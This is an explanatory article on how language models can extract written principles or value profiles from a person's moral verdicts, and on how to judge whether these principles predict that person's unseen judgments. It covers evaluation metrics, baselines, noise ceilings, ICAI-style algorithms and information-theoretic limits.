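# How well principles extracted by language models predict people's unseen moral judgments

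## What is predicted, from what, and how success is measured

People who read the same story about a family quarrel often disagree about who behaved badly. To predict which side a particular person will take, a language model can read some of that person's past moral judgments and write a few general principles that fit them. The same model or another one then uses the principles to predict judgments that weren't used to write them. Researchers want such predictions so they can fit AI systems to individual users and study why people disagree. They like written principles because a person can read them, object to them and change them, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

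Suppose a woman judges twenty everyday conflicts. Was it acceptable for a man to ask his girlfriend to stay out of the apartment for poker night? To skip a friend's wedding? To refuse to pay for a daughter's wedding? She answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable" each time. The woman is invented, but Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *SOLAR*, collected real verdicts on conflicts like these from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A language model now receives fifteen of the woman's twenty answers and writes three sentences:

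- Nobody owes another adult money for a celebration.
- A partner's needs come before plans with friends.
- Backing out of a promise is wrong once others have relied on it.

Five conflicts remain. In one, a father refuses to contribute to his daughter's wedding after she cancelled the previous one. The sentence about money supports "acceptable", but if he had promised to pay, the sentence about promises would support "unacceptable", and the model would have to choose between them. Suppose the model's predictions match the woman's answers on four of the five conflicts. This 80% accuracy means very little on its own, because coin flips would get at least four right about 19% of the time, and if she found four of the five acts acceptable, a program that always prints "acceptable" would do just as well.

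The woman is the rater, a word for the person and never for the language model, and her answer to one conflict is a verdict. A principle is a general statement in ordinary language that favours some verdicts over others. The three sentences together make up a constitution, meaning a list of principles that a model has induced from a set of judgments. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the task as a search for the best short list:

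c* = arg max over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o denotes the original judgments, p_M(c) denotes language model M's judgments when given constitution c, and agreement is the percentage of cases in which the two match. The cap n keeps the list of principles short. The judgments are choices between two chatbot replies rather than moral verdicts, but the formula does not depend on this difference.

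A value profile serves the same purpose in a looser form, as a free-text description of one rater's values that a language model writes from that rater's verdicts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea and tested it on political opinions, hate speech, toxicity, chat preferences and one dataset of moral judgments.

The inducing model writes the principles and the applying model predicts from them, though the same model may do both. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, split the applying model's work into two steps. Each principle yields a vote on the case, or an abstention if it does not apply, and then a combination rule such as a majority vote turns the votes into one prediction. They argue that a score measures the constitution together with whatever applies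 it. Findeis and colleagues illustrate this, again with chat preferences. They reversed the labels of a preference dataset, so that the worse reply counted as the better one, and had GPT-4o write constitutions for the reversed data. GPT-4o predicted the reversed labels better with these constitutions than without them, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

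### Old verdicts, new verdicts, new raters

The easiest test is whether the principles reproduce the fifteen verdicts they came from. Findeis and colleagues ran this kind of test for two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbot replies. One user had made nine choices and the other twelve, too few to set any aside for testing. Each user's three-principle constitution improved the model's match with that user's choices but carried over poorly to the other user. The constitutions therefore summarize the recorded choices, but they are weak evidence about a new choice, because the procedure keeps candidate principles for matching the choices already recorded. A principle that is unrelated to the user and has a 50% chance of matching each choice would match at least eight of nine about 2% of the time. Among two hundred such candidates, about four would match that well.

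Predicting new verdicts by the same rater, as with the woman's last five conflicts, is a different test. The test is valid only if those verdicts are not used to write, select or tune the principles. Clifford and colleagues, for example, discard and rewrite weak principles using a subsample of the training data, not the test data. Near-duplicate cases can also leak answers, less obviously. If the fifteen conflicts and the five both include a father who will not pay for a wedding, a correct prediction may only show that the model repeated the earlier verdict.

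One can also predict for raters who were not in the applying model's training data. Sorensen and colleagues train their applying model on half of the raters and test it on the other half, over five random splits. They put some of each test rater's ratings, always at least two, into the value profile and use the rest as targets. The profile therefore gives the model information from the unseen rater's own ratings. Predicting for an unseen rater is harder when the model gets only the rater's age and country, or a constitution for some group. In the dataset of moral judgments, Sorensen and colleagues treat each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so the "raters" there are not people.

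Only scores on held-out verdicts measure predictive validity, whether the rater is familiar or new. It also matters whether the cases are new. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers, with no principles involved, on about 210,000 Reddit verdicts and split the data in three ways. With a random split, accuracy was between 84% and 86%. It stayed in that range for four of the five methods when the raters were new but the posts were familiar. When the posts were new, it fell to between 67% and 70%, slightly below the 71% achieved by always predicting the more common verdict. The classifiers had probably learned how the crowd judged each post, which helps predict another person's verdict on that post but doesn't help with a post nobody has judged. Reporting only the 86% for "unseen raters" would therefore be accurate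 but would tell readers almost nothing about performance on unseen moral questions.

Good prediction does not show that the principles are the rater's real reasons. Different constitutions can fit the same verdicts equally well, as Findeis and colleagues point out, and a principle may only correlate with the rater's actual reasons.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and log loss

Accuracy is the share of verdicts predicted correctly. Papers on constitutions also call it "agreement" or "reconstruction accuracy". The accuracy of a single principle, however, counts only the cases where that principle applies, and the share of such cases is the principle's coverage. In one of the chat datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined, the principle of preferring a numbered list applied to 12% of the comparisons and was right in 73% of those, so predictions for the other 88% must come from something else.

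Accuracy is misleading when a rater nearly always gives the same verdict. In Lee and Goldwasser's data, the two most lopsided raters together called 3,251 acts acceptable and 269 unacceptable, so 92% of their verdicts were "acceptable". On 100 verdicts with that balance, a program that always answers "acceptable" is 92% accurate. A predictor that correctly identifies five of the eight "unacceptable" verdicts but mislabels seven "acceptable" ones is only 90% accurate, even though it has learned something about the rater.

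Macro F1 corrects for this. For each label one computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct uses of the label, FP the wrong uses and FN the times it was missing where it belonged. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, so the rare one weighs as much as the common one. The constant program earns 0.96 on "acceptable" and zero on "unacceptable", which averages to 48 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The other predictor earns 0.94 and 0.50, which averages to 72.

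Lee and Goldwasser chose macro F1 for this reason, and it revealed a weakness in several of their comparison models. These classifiers, fine-tuned on each rater's history, scored between 65 and 71 over all eight raters but between 48 and 59 on the lopsided pair. The lowest of those scores is about what the constant program gets. Similarly, in the Reddit study by Plepi and colleagues, a method that puts a sample of the rater's past comments in front of the new post reached 70.2% accuracy on new raters with a macro F1 of 41.2. Always giving the majority label would produce the same two scores. The study lists a macro F1 baseline of 50, which comes from guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency. A constant guess scores lower, so it helps to check which baseline a paper uses.

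Both measures count each prediction as right or wrong, regardless of how confident the model was. Log loss takes confidence into account. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual verdict, averaged over verdicts, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives both possible verdicts a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Always giving "acceptable" a probability of 92% for the lopsided raters lowers the loss to 0.28. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, with a loss of 4.6 on a verdict to which the model gave a probability of only 1%.

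Log loss can capture information that accuracy misses. Suppose a rater finds an act unacceptable, and a value profile lowers the model's probability of "acceptable" from 92% to 60%. The model still predicts "acceptable", so its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on that verdict falls from 2.5 to 0.9 because it now gives the correct answer a probability of 40% instead of 8%. Sorensen and colleagues base their main measure, usable information, on such drops in the loss on held-out ratings. However, few people have a feel for log loss values, and a real drop in loss may change very few predictions, so it is best to use both measures.

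### What a score has to beat

The weakest baseline is chance, which is 50% accurate with two labels and less accurate with more labels. The next is the majority verdict, which can mean either the rater's own most common answer, as in the 92% example above, or the answer most other people give on the same case. The second is usually harder to beat on moral questions where people largely agree, but it is available only when other people have judged the case.

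Papers sometimes leave out a comparison with the same language model given no information about the rater. These models are trained on an enormous amount of human moral opinion and can guess a typical verdict. On a set of chat preferences that already matched the model's defaults, the model scored high with the constitutions of Findeis and colleagues, but it scored about as high without them. The next baseline adds demographic facts such as age, sex, country and politics, the usual basis for predicting individuals' judgments before anyone has asked them about the matter at hand.

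The most important comparison for principles is with direct prediction, where a model is given the rater's past verdicts and predicts the new one without extracting principles first. Because the principles come from those verdicts, they can hardly contain more information about the rater, but they might present it in a form that a model uses better. A fair comparison requires giving both methods the same verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues do this, and they also train a separate model to predict from each kind of information, so that no format does worse merely because the model wasn't trained on it.

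Lee and Goldwasser add a control that deserves wider use, in which the model is given someone else's comments instead of the rater's. With comments by randomly chosen Reddit users in the prompt, GPT-4o predicted the raters' moral verdicts with a macro F1 of 72. Randomly chosen comments by the rater being predicted raised this only to 75, so most of the score did not depend on information about the rater.

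*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised around the model Claude Opus 5.5) gives an unusually full set of comparisons. Its 1,052 American participants answered General Social Survey questions about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, rather than making moral judgments about cases. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped in substance with the material in the prompts.

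| What the predictor has | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview with the person | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
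| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The row with other survey answers comes closest to direct prediction. Its 69.3% accuracy is 34 points above chance (35%) and 10 points above always guessing the most common answer. Demographics add about one point. Reporting only the 69.3% and the 35% would lead readers to greatly overestimate how much the model's accuracy depends on information about the individual.

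### The noise ceiling

The last row of the table is below 100% because people do not always give the same judgment when asked about the same case again, and no model can be expected to predict these changes. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy possible given that inconsistency. Researchers who predict neural recordings use the same idea. They present a stimulus several times, measure how much the response varies, and judge a model against the consistent part of the response. Without that step, they may underestimate the model, according to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023).

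For verdicts with two options the ceiling follows from a short calculation. Assume that a rater has a stable verdict on each case and gives it with probability q, at least one half, independently at each sitting. Two sittings agree if the stable verdict comes out both times, with probability q², or neither time, with probability (1−q)². The expected agreement A is therefore

A = q² + (1−q)²

and, solving for q,

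q = (1 + √(2A−1)) / 2

If a rater agrees with herself 82% of the time, 2A−1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and q is 0.9. A predictor that doesn't know her mood on the day does best by naming her stable verdict every time, which limits its accuracy to 90%. This ceiling is well above her 82% retest agreement because retesting compares two noisy answers, while a predictor's answer need not be noisy. Her inconsistency also limits log loss, which cannot average below about 0.33 when q is 0.9.

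Many papers divide accuracy by retest agreement instead. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7% for digital twins, which are models that answer as one particular person, and gives this as "about 87.7% of the human test-retest benchmark". That implies a benchmark near 82%. If all the questions had two options and the assumptions above held, the ceiling would be near 90%, and the twins' accuracy would be about 80% of it. Both ratios are valid, but the more common one gives a higher figure because it compares accuracy with people's consistency rather than with the highest accuracy a model could reach.

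The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a person gives their more common answer with the same probability, q, in every case. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) measured q almost directly by giving people the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions and counting how often each person gave their more common answer. People nearly always gave it on easy choices, but clearly less often on controversial ones. When q varies like this, the formula gives too high a ceiling. If a rater always gives the same answer on half the cases and tosses a coin on the other half, her two sittings agree 75% of the time, and the formula yields a ceiling of 85%. The true ceiling is 75%, because the best possible predictor gets all of the first half right and only half of the coin tosses. In general, the true ceiling lies between the retest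 agreement and the formula's value. For 82% agreement, that is between 82% and 90%, and only repeated verdicts on the same cases can narrow the range further.

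## How a language model turns verdicts into principles and principles into predictions

How close a prediction comes to the noise ceiling depends on some fairly mundane choices: what the inducing model sees when it writes a principle, which principles survive, and what happens when two of them favour different verdicts. Most published procedures build on Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, which Findeis and colleagues designed for choices between two chatbot replies. It carries over to moral verdicts with small changes. Suppose an invented rater has judged these six acts:

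| Case | What happened | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A man tells a stranger that the car he is selling has never been in an accident, though it has. | wrong |
| Essay | A student tells his teacher that he wrote an essay that his sister wrote. | wrong |
| Chase | A girl tells a gang of strangers that she hasn't seen the boy they are chasing, though she has. | acceptable |
| Move | A man promises to help a colleague move house and goes to a concert instead. | wrong |
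| Secret | A woman promises to keep a friend's secret and tells it at a dinner. | wrong |
| Lunch | A man misses a lunch he promised his sister because he is driving an injured cyclist to hospital. | acceptable |

The held-out verdict concerns a seventh case. A man promised to give a friend her car keys whenever she asked. She asks for them while drunk, and he says he has lost them.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

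Findeis and colleagues want the short list of principles with the highest agreement, but they can't test every possible list. A hundred candidates can form about 75 million different lists of five, and a model would have to judge every case under each list. The algorithm therefore scores principles one at a time and builds the list from the best ones. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen principles work well together.

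The inducing model starts with a single case. In the original version, it receives two replies and a person's choice between them, which it must explain with rules of ten words or fewer. Findeis and colleagues run two prompts on every pair because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits. One prompt is neutral, and in the other they tell the model that the person was picking out bad replies. To study individual users, they instead prompt the model for rules specific to the topic and forbid general advice.

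With moral verdicts, the model would receive one act and one verdict, which gives it less to work with than two replies it can contrast. From the car and the essay it might infer "Lying is wrong", and from the move and the secret "Breaking a promise is wrong". From the chase it could infer "Protecting someone from harm is acceptable", but it could equally infer "Lying to strangers is acceptable", since both fit that one verdict.

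The model writes candidate principles for each case without seeing the other cases, so many of them nearly repeat one another. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and k-means clustering uses these lists to sort the principles into k groups. The algorithm then keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random. Findeis and colleagues warn against setting k too low, because good principles may then be discarded before they are tested. For example, "Lying is wrong" and "Lying to strangers is acceptable" favour opposite verdicts, but they could land in the same group because they are both about lying, and the algorithm would then keep at most one of them.

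To test the principles, a model then receives a batch of them and a case without its verdict. It states which answer each principle favours, or that the principle does not apply. Batching saves money, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answer on one principle may influence its answer on the next. The algorithm compares the model's votes with the recorded verdicts. In the table below, a hit is a vote that matches the rater's verdict, a miss is one that does not, and a dash means that the principle does not apply.

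| Case and verdict | Lying is wrong | Breaking a promise is wrong | Protecting someone from harm is acceptable | Lying to strangers is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: wrong | wrong (hit) | – | – | acceptable (miss) |
| Essay: wrong | wrong (hit) | – | – | – |
| Chase: acceptable | wrong (miss) | – | acceptable (hit) | acceptable (hit) |
| Move: wrong | – | wrong (hit) | – | – |
| Secret: wrong | – | wrong (hit) | – | – |
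| Lunch: acceptable | – | wrong (miss) | acceptable (hit) | – |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy where it applies | 67% | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| Hits minus misses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last step, the algorithm discards principles that don't help reproduce the verdicts. This removes the one about strangers, which gets one verdict right and one wrong. By default, the algorithm also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the cases, on the grounds that it is too specific to generalize. With six verdicts, this rule removes only principles that apply to no cases, because one case is already 17% of the total. With a thousand verdicts, a principle must apply to at least a hundred cases. If a rater had a firm view about promises to dying people but only thirty cases involved such a promise, the rule would discard that principle.

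The algorithm ranks the remaining principles by hits minus misses and keeps the top n, which Findeis and colleagues usually set to five. For N cases, a principle with coverage c and accuracy a scores

hits − misses = N · c · (2a − 1)

so breadth can make up for poor accuracy. Over 1,000 verdicts, a principle that applies everywhere and is right 55% of the time scores 100. A principle that applies to 100 cases and is always right gets the same score.

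This creates a problem for moral verdicts that doesn't arise with chat data. If a rater finds 92% of acts acceptable, the empty principle "Ordinary behaviour is acceptable" could score as much as 840 over 1,000 verdicts and rank first, though it gives no information about what the rater objects to. Clifford and colleagues present each pair of chat replies in both orders, so a principle that always favours the first reply is right exactly half the time and scores zero. Moral verdicts have no such symmetry, so anyone who applies ICAI to them would have to balance the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable verdicts first, or score principles by how much they improve on always predicting the rater's most common answer.

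Findeis and colleagues can also make the final list more varied by grouping the best principles again and keeping only the top one from each group. This step isn't needed in the example. With n set to three, the constitution consists of the principle about protection, followed by those about lying and promises, which tie for second place.

### When the principles disagree

The man with the car keys lies and breaks a promise so that a drunk friend won't drive. The principles about lying and promises yield votes for "wrong", and the principle about protection yields one for "acceptable".

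Under a majority vote, the prediction is "wrong", by two votes to one. Under a priority order, which Clifford and colleagues call a priority vote, only the most accurate applicable principle counts. Here that is the principle about protection, which was right both times it applied, so the prediction is "acceptable".

The priority order reproduces all six old verdicts directly. The majority vote ties on the chase and the lunch, but Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of whichever option they list first, so it also reproduces all six if that option is "acceptable". The six verdicts therefore give no reason to prefer either rule, yet the rules make opposite predictions about the keys. Somebody who excused both the girl's lie and the missed lunch would probably excuse this man too, but the majority vote cannot predict this because it gives serious and minor reasons the same weight.

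Majority votes are also sensitive to repetition. If the clustering had missed the duplicate principle "Preventing an injury is acceptable", the vote on the keys would be tied at two each, and the tie-break would change the prediction to "acceptable". The duplicate wouldn't affect a priority order.

Clifford and colleagues deal with repetition when they choose the list. They start with no principles and repeatedly add the one that most improves the accuracy of the majority vote on the training cases, until they have 30. This favors principles that correct the mistakes of those already chosen, because a near-copy rarely improves accuracy. In the example, this procedure would start with lying or promises. Either one alone gets three of the six verdicts right, if a case without any votes counts as a tie, while protection alone gets two. Ranking by hits minus misses puts protection first, so if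 each procedure could choose only one principle, they would make opposite predictions about the keys.

One can also learn the combination rule from the votes. A decision tree checks one vote at a time and branches on the result. Here it could first check whether the principle about protection applies and, if so, predict "acceptable". Otherwise it would move on to lying and then to promises. This tree is just the priority order drawn as a diagram. Small trees are good at such rules and bad at counting, as Clifford and colleagues prove. Let d be an odd number of principles that all apply. An endpoint of the tree can safely predict "acceptable" only if the path to it has already fixed (d+1)/2 votes for "acceptable", since otherwise the remaining votes could overturn the majority. At most (d−1)/2 votes are then still open, so the endpoint covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. But half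 of all possible patterns, 2^(d−1) of them, have a majority for "acceptable". The tree therefore needs at least

2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

endpoints. With 29 principles that is 16,384, while a priority order, even with abstentions, takes only 59. A researcher who limits the size of the tree to keep it readable has thus nearly ruled out majority voting before seeing any data. Clifford and colleagues also try gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees and so can approximate a count, but nobody can read the result at a glance.

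Weighting the votes is a middle option between counting them and ranking the principles. VibeCheck, a related system that Findeis and colleagues mention, fits a logistic regression that weights each feature by how well it helps predict people's choices. With this method, the prediction about the keys would depend on whether protection outweighs lying and promises combined, but six verdicts are far too few to estimate the weights.

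For their own predictions, Findeis and colleagues put the whole constitution into a prompt with the case and let the applying model choose, instead of using any of these rules. This is known as a model judge. They instruct the model to follow the principles that apply and to answer at random if none does. When they study individual users, they add that the model must not follow its own opinion. They don't tell it how to resolve a conflict between two principles, or that the list runs from best to worst. In the keys example, the model might well predict "acceptable" by putting safety above a promise, but that ranking would come from its training, not from the rater.

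Such help from the judge is a problem if the constitution is meant to explain the rater, but it matters less if the only goal is prediction. A model judge has one advantage over a majority vote, which is that it reads the case. A majority vote uses only the votes, and a vote for "wrong" is the same whether the man lied about car keys or about a murder. On held-out chat preferences, all these rules have accuracies within a few points of one another.

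### Rewriting weak principles

ICAI either keeps a candidate principle as the model first wrote it or discards it. In ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues add a repair step, which changes how candidates are produced but not how the voting works. They added it because many of ICAI's principles applied to almost no cases, and many of the broader ones were so vague that the model applying them had to decide what they meant.

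ICAI+ begins with a slightly different prompt, which allows 20 words per principle and instructs the model writing the principles to turn specific differences into principles that could apply elsewhere. Clifford and colleagues then set aside up to 100 labelled cases from the training data and test each candidate on them one case at a time, dropping bad ones early. For most of the models they used, once a principle has been tested on 50 cases, it must apply to at least 2% of those tested so far, a looser threshold than ICAI's default of 10%. Once it has produced more than four votes, at least 55% of them must be correct.

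Early filtering will discard some good principles because five votes are not much evidence. A principle that is right 70% of the time in the long run has a 16% chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, which is enough to remove it, and the check continues after the fifth vote. Clifford and colleagues accept this loss to avoid fully testing many bad principles, and they keep generating candidates until they have 50.

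Principles with accuracy above 65% pass unchanged. Those between 55% and 65% go back to the inducing model with some cases where they fail and some where they succeed. The model has to identify when the principle fails and add a condition or exception that corrects the failures without losing the successes. The new version joins the pool and goes through the same test.

"Lying is wrong" is 67% accurate on the six verdicts, slightly above the level at which the model would rewrite it. Suppose it had scored 60% on a larger sample. The model would then be given the chase as a case the principle got wrong, and the car and the essay as cases it got right, and it might write "Lying is wrong unless it protects someone from harm". If the principle about promises gets the same exception, neither principle supports "wrong" in the case of the keys any longer, and the majority vote and the priority order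 both predict "acceptable".

The rewrite moves the ranking of safety over honesty out of the combination rule and into the sentences, where a reader can see and object to it. I think this is the main attraction of ICAI+ for moral verdicts, where people's principles usually have exceptions.

But exceptions make a principle longer, and two applying models may read the longer sentence differently. One may take it to support "acceptable" for a protective lie, while the other takes it not to apply. Rewriting can also lead to overfitting, because ICAI+ tests a rewritten principle on the same sample of cases that supplied the failures. An exception that accounts for two odd verdicts will look like an improvement on that sample even if it helps nowhere else. Accuracy on held-out cases remains a fair measure, but the accuracy used to select a rewritten principle for the list is probably inflated.

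The repairs also require more model calls to find principles. Clifford and colleagues estimate about 2,000 calls per run with ICAI+, compared with about 100 with ICAI. To compensate, they test 50 principles on the full training data instead of 100, which cuts the calls for voting from about 10,000 to 5,000.

### Other ways to find candidates

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, attribute ICAI's weak principles to the way it explains one case at a time. One principle from their test runs favoured replies that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Because ICAI then picks one principle at random from each group, such a principle can end up representing its whole group. Their simpler fix is to ask for more general principles and keep the one closest to the centre of each group.

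Henneking and Beger's more ambitious version groups the cases before the language model writes any principles. They use three embedding models to represent the content, style and sentiment of each reply. They then subtract the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one, cluster the differences, and pick sets of three pairs that differ in similar ways. The language model has to find principles that explain all three choices. Findeis and colleagues describe a method by Kostolansky that also clusters before writing principles.

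Grouping should help with moral verdicts too. A model that sees the chase and the lunch together is unlikely to propose "Lying to strangers is acceptable", because nobody lies in the lunch story. But the subtraction doesn't work here, because a single act has no rejected alternative, and it isn't obvious how else to group the cases. An embedding of the stories might put the chase with the car because both involve lying to strangers, but comparing the chase with the lunch would be more useful.

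Henneking and Beger also try including numerical ratings of both replies in the prompt to indicate how strong each preference was. Raters in a moral study could supply the same information by marking acts as slightly or seriously wrong.

Another approach is to collect more than one explanation of the same case. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play several personas who debate why a person preferred one piece of creative writing to another. It draws principles from their competing rationales, then predicts choices with a model judge or a decision tree. In the lunch case, one persona might point to the cyclist's injury and another to how little the sister loses, and later verdicts could show which reason predicts better. The rationales are still a model's guesses, whereas *Beyond Preferences* (2026) grounds its principles in people's own reasons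 and values.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a language model's guesses about why somebody chose a reply. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to describe each input with a few features from a large set, to find how paired replies differ. A regression on people's choices then estimates which differences people liked or disliked. This separates what a dataset can measure from what people in it prefer, which matters just as much for moral verdicts. None of the six cases involves theft or cruelty to animals, so no method could learn from them what the rater thinks of either.

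Lee and Goldwasser search a Reddit user's past comments by the trade-offs between values that they contain.

### Value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues call their method an autoencoder, after networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Here the compressed form is the value profile, which the inducing model, or encoder, writes in ordinary text. The applying model, or decoder, receives the profile and a new case and gives a probability for each possible rating. The method uses no candidates or votes.

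For the man in the example, the encoder might write, "He values honesty and expects people to keep their word, but he puts safety first." A decoder that reads this could assign an 85% probability to "acceptable" in the keys case. The profile includes a ranking of his values, which a plain list of principles lacks unless someone adds an order or exceptions. A profile can also express doubt or describe a mood, and its statements don't each have to be a rule that favours one verdict.

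Training lowers the decoder's log loss on ratings that the encoder did not receive, whereas ICAI scores its principles on the same verdicts it derived them from. Sorensen and colleagues vary how many of a rater's ratings the encoder receives, so the decoder trains on profiles based on both short and long histories.

Sorensen and colleagues prompt the encoder without training it, partly because prompting alone already worked well and partly to keep the profiles readable and the method usable on other datasets. If they trained both models together, the encoder could start producing odd phrases that help the decoder but mean nothing to a person, which would defeat the main purpose of using text. As encoders, they compare two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The decoder is the smaller Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters. They train it for only one pass through the data,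 because more passes tend to make its probabilities overconfident.

Training gives the decoder information from other raters that a merely prompted model lacks. For example, it can learn that people whose profiles stress honesty still tend to excuse a lie that prevents an injury. Some of the decoder's accuracy then comes from other people's ratings rather than the profile, much as some of a model judge's accuracy comes from its own views. Training also requires many raters, so a researcher with only one person's verdicts could run ICAI but could not train a decoder.

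Value profiles are harder to check sentence by sentence than ICAI's principles. With ICAI, one can look up that "Lying is wrong" applied to three cases and failed in one. Value profiles have no such record for "he puts safety first", and no step removes a sentence that fits the rater's verdicts badly. But one can edit the profile, for example by deleting that clause, and see whether the probability for the keys changes.

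Sorensen and colleagues do test whole profiles against ratings when they sort raters into groups. They take 100 of the profiles the encoder wrote and measure how well the decoder predicts each rater's ratings from each profile. They then choose a small set of profiles, such as two or eight, that minimizes the total loss when every rater gets the best-fitting one. They assign a new rater whichever of these profiles best predicts the ratings that person has already given, even though the encoder wrote it about someone else.

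## Theory: what a short summary of someone's judgments must lose

A value profile can replace two hundred verdicts with four sentences, but usually some information is lost. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon began, gives the smallest possible loss for a summary of a given length. Here, the rate is the summary's length in bits per verdict, and the distortion, D, is the share of verdicts that someone gets wrong when reconstructing them from the summary.

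Suppose a rater finds a share p of all acts unacceptable, with no pattern in which ones. The lowest rate that keeps the error down to D is then

R(D) = H(p) − H(D)

as long as D is no larger than p or 1−p. H is the binary entropy,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x)

which measures, in bits, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The reasoning behind the formula is short, as Krishnamachari (2026) shows in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*. Someone who has the reconstructed verdicts and also knows which of them are wrong can recover all the originals, which contain H(p) bits each. Knowing which ones are wrong accounts for at most H(D) of those bits, so the summary has to supply the rest.

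For a rater who finds half of all acts unacceptable, H(p) is 1. If the summary may get a quarter of the verdicts wrong, H(0.25) is about 0.81, and the rate is about 0.19 bits per verdict. The same formula gives the minimum length for other accuracies:

| Verdicts reproduced | Bits needed for 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 75% | 189 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

The first ten-point gain in accuracy takes 29 bits, and the last takes 469. A rater who gives one verdict much more often than the other can be described in fewer bits. If she finds only 8% of acts unacceptable, a summary of zero bits reproduces 92% of her verdicts, and 402 bits are enough for all 1,000.

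Comparing these figures with real principles requires measuring English sentences in bits. A language model provides one measure, because a text to which it gives probability P can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits, so more predictable sentences take fewer bits. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) measured one-sentence prompts for detecting hate speech this way. The prompts ranged from about 25 bits for "Is this hate speech?" to about 120 for a long question that lists race, religion and other characteristics. Three 100-bit principles would total 300 bits, which in theory is enough to reproduce 81% of 1,000 patternless verdicts.

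No real constitution could do this. The most efficient code would treat each text as an arbitrary label, so that "Lying is wrong" might stand for one particular list of a thousand answers. Almost all such codes are ruled out because principles have to keep their ordinary meaning.

But real verdicts also have patterns, and the model applying the summary reads the case. If it already predicts 80% of a rater's verdicts correctly without knowing anything about her, the summary only has to describe where she departs from those predictions. Reaching 90% accuracy then takes H(0.2) − H(0.1), or about 0.25 bits per verdict, instead of 0.53, and even less if her departures follow a rule.

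The formula also describes the limit for very long lists of verdicts, and short lists need more bits per verdict. Krishnamachari's simplest example, adapted to verdicts, is a one-bit summary of two verdicts from a balanced rater. The summary can record the first verdict, and the reader can guess that the second is the same. This gets 75% of verdicts right on average, and no other one-bit summary does better. But it uses 0.5 bits per verdict, while the formula gives 0.19 for the same accuracy. For a lopsided rater, the excess bits per verdict shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of verdicts, so halving the excess takes four times as many verdicts.

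### Keeping only what predicts new verdicts

Reproducing old verdicts isn't the real goal. If the woman from the first example called one act unacceptable because she misread the story, a summary that includes this verdict scores better under rate-distortion theory but predicts her next verdict no better. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, deal with this by letting a second variable determine what is worth keeping. In the present case, X is the rater's past verdicts together with the cases, Y is her verdicts on new cases, and T is the summary. The best summary minimizes

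I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term is what the summary retains about the old verdicts, and the second is what it reveals about the new ones. The constant β sets how much the second matters. At β = 0 every rater gets the same empty summary, and as β grows the summaries become more and more detailed. Tishby and colleagues compare this to a transcript of speech, which contains far less information than the sound recording but loses none of the words.

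With this method, nobody has to choose a measure of error, because one follows from the mathematics. The cost of giving a rater with record x the summary t is

Σ P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / P(y|t)]

summed over the possible new verdicts y. This is the divergence between the prediction from her full record and the prediction from the summary. Two raters with quite different records can therefore share a summary at no cost if the records lead to the same predictions. One may have excused a lie that saved a child, and the other a broken window that let someone put out a fire.

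A short summary has to lose information about past judgments, but it need not lose anything useful for predicting new ones. If the woman decided every case by one rule, a single sentence stating it could preserve all the useful information. Most raters probably fall between following one rule and having no pattern at all. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the curve of useful information against summary length as monotonic and concave, so longer summaries never do worse but bring diminishing returns.

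*The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that a summary with k possible values can hold at most log₂ k bits of information about its source. When Sorensen and colleagues sort raters into eight groups and give each group one profile, knowing a rater's group gives at most three bits of information about that rater, however long the profiles are.

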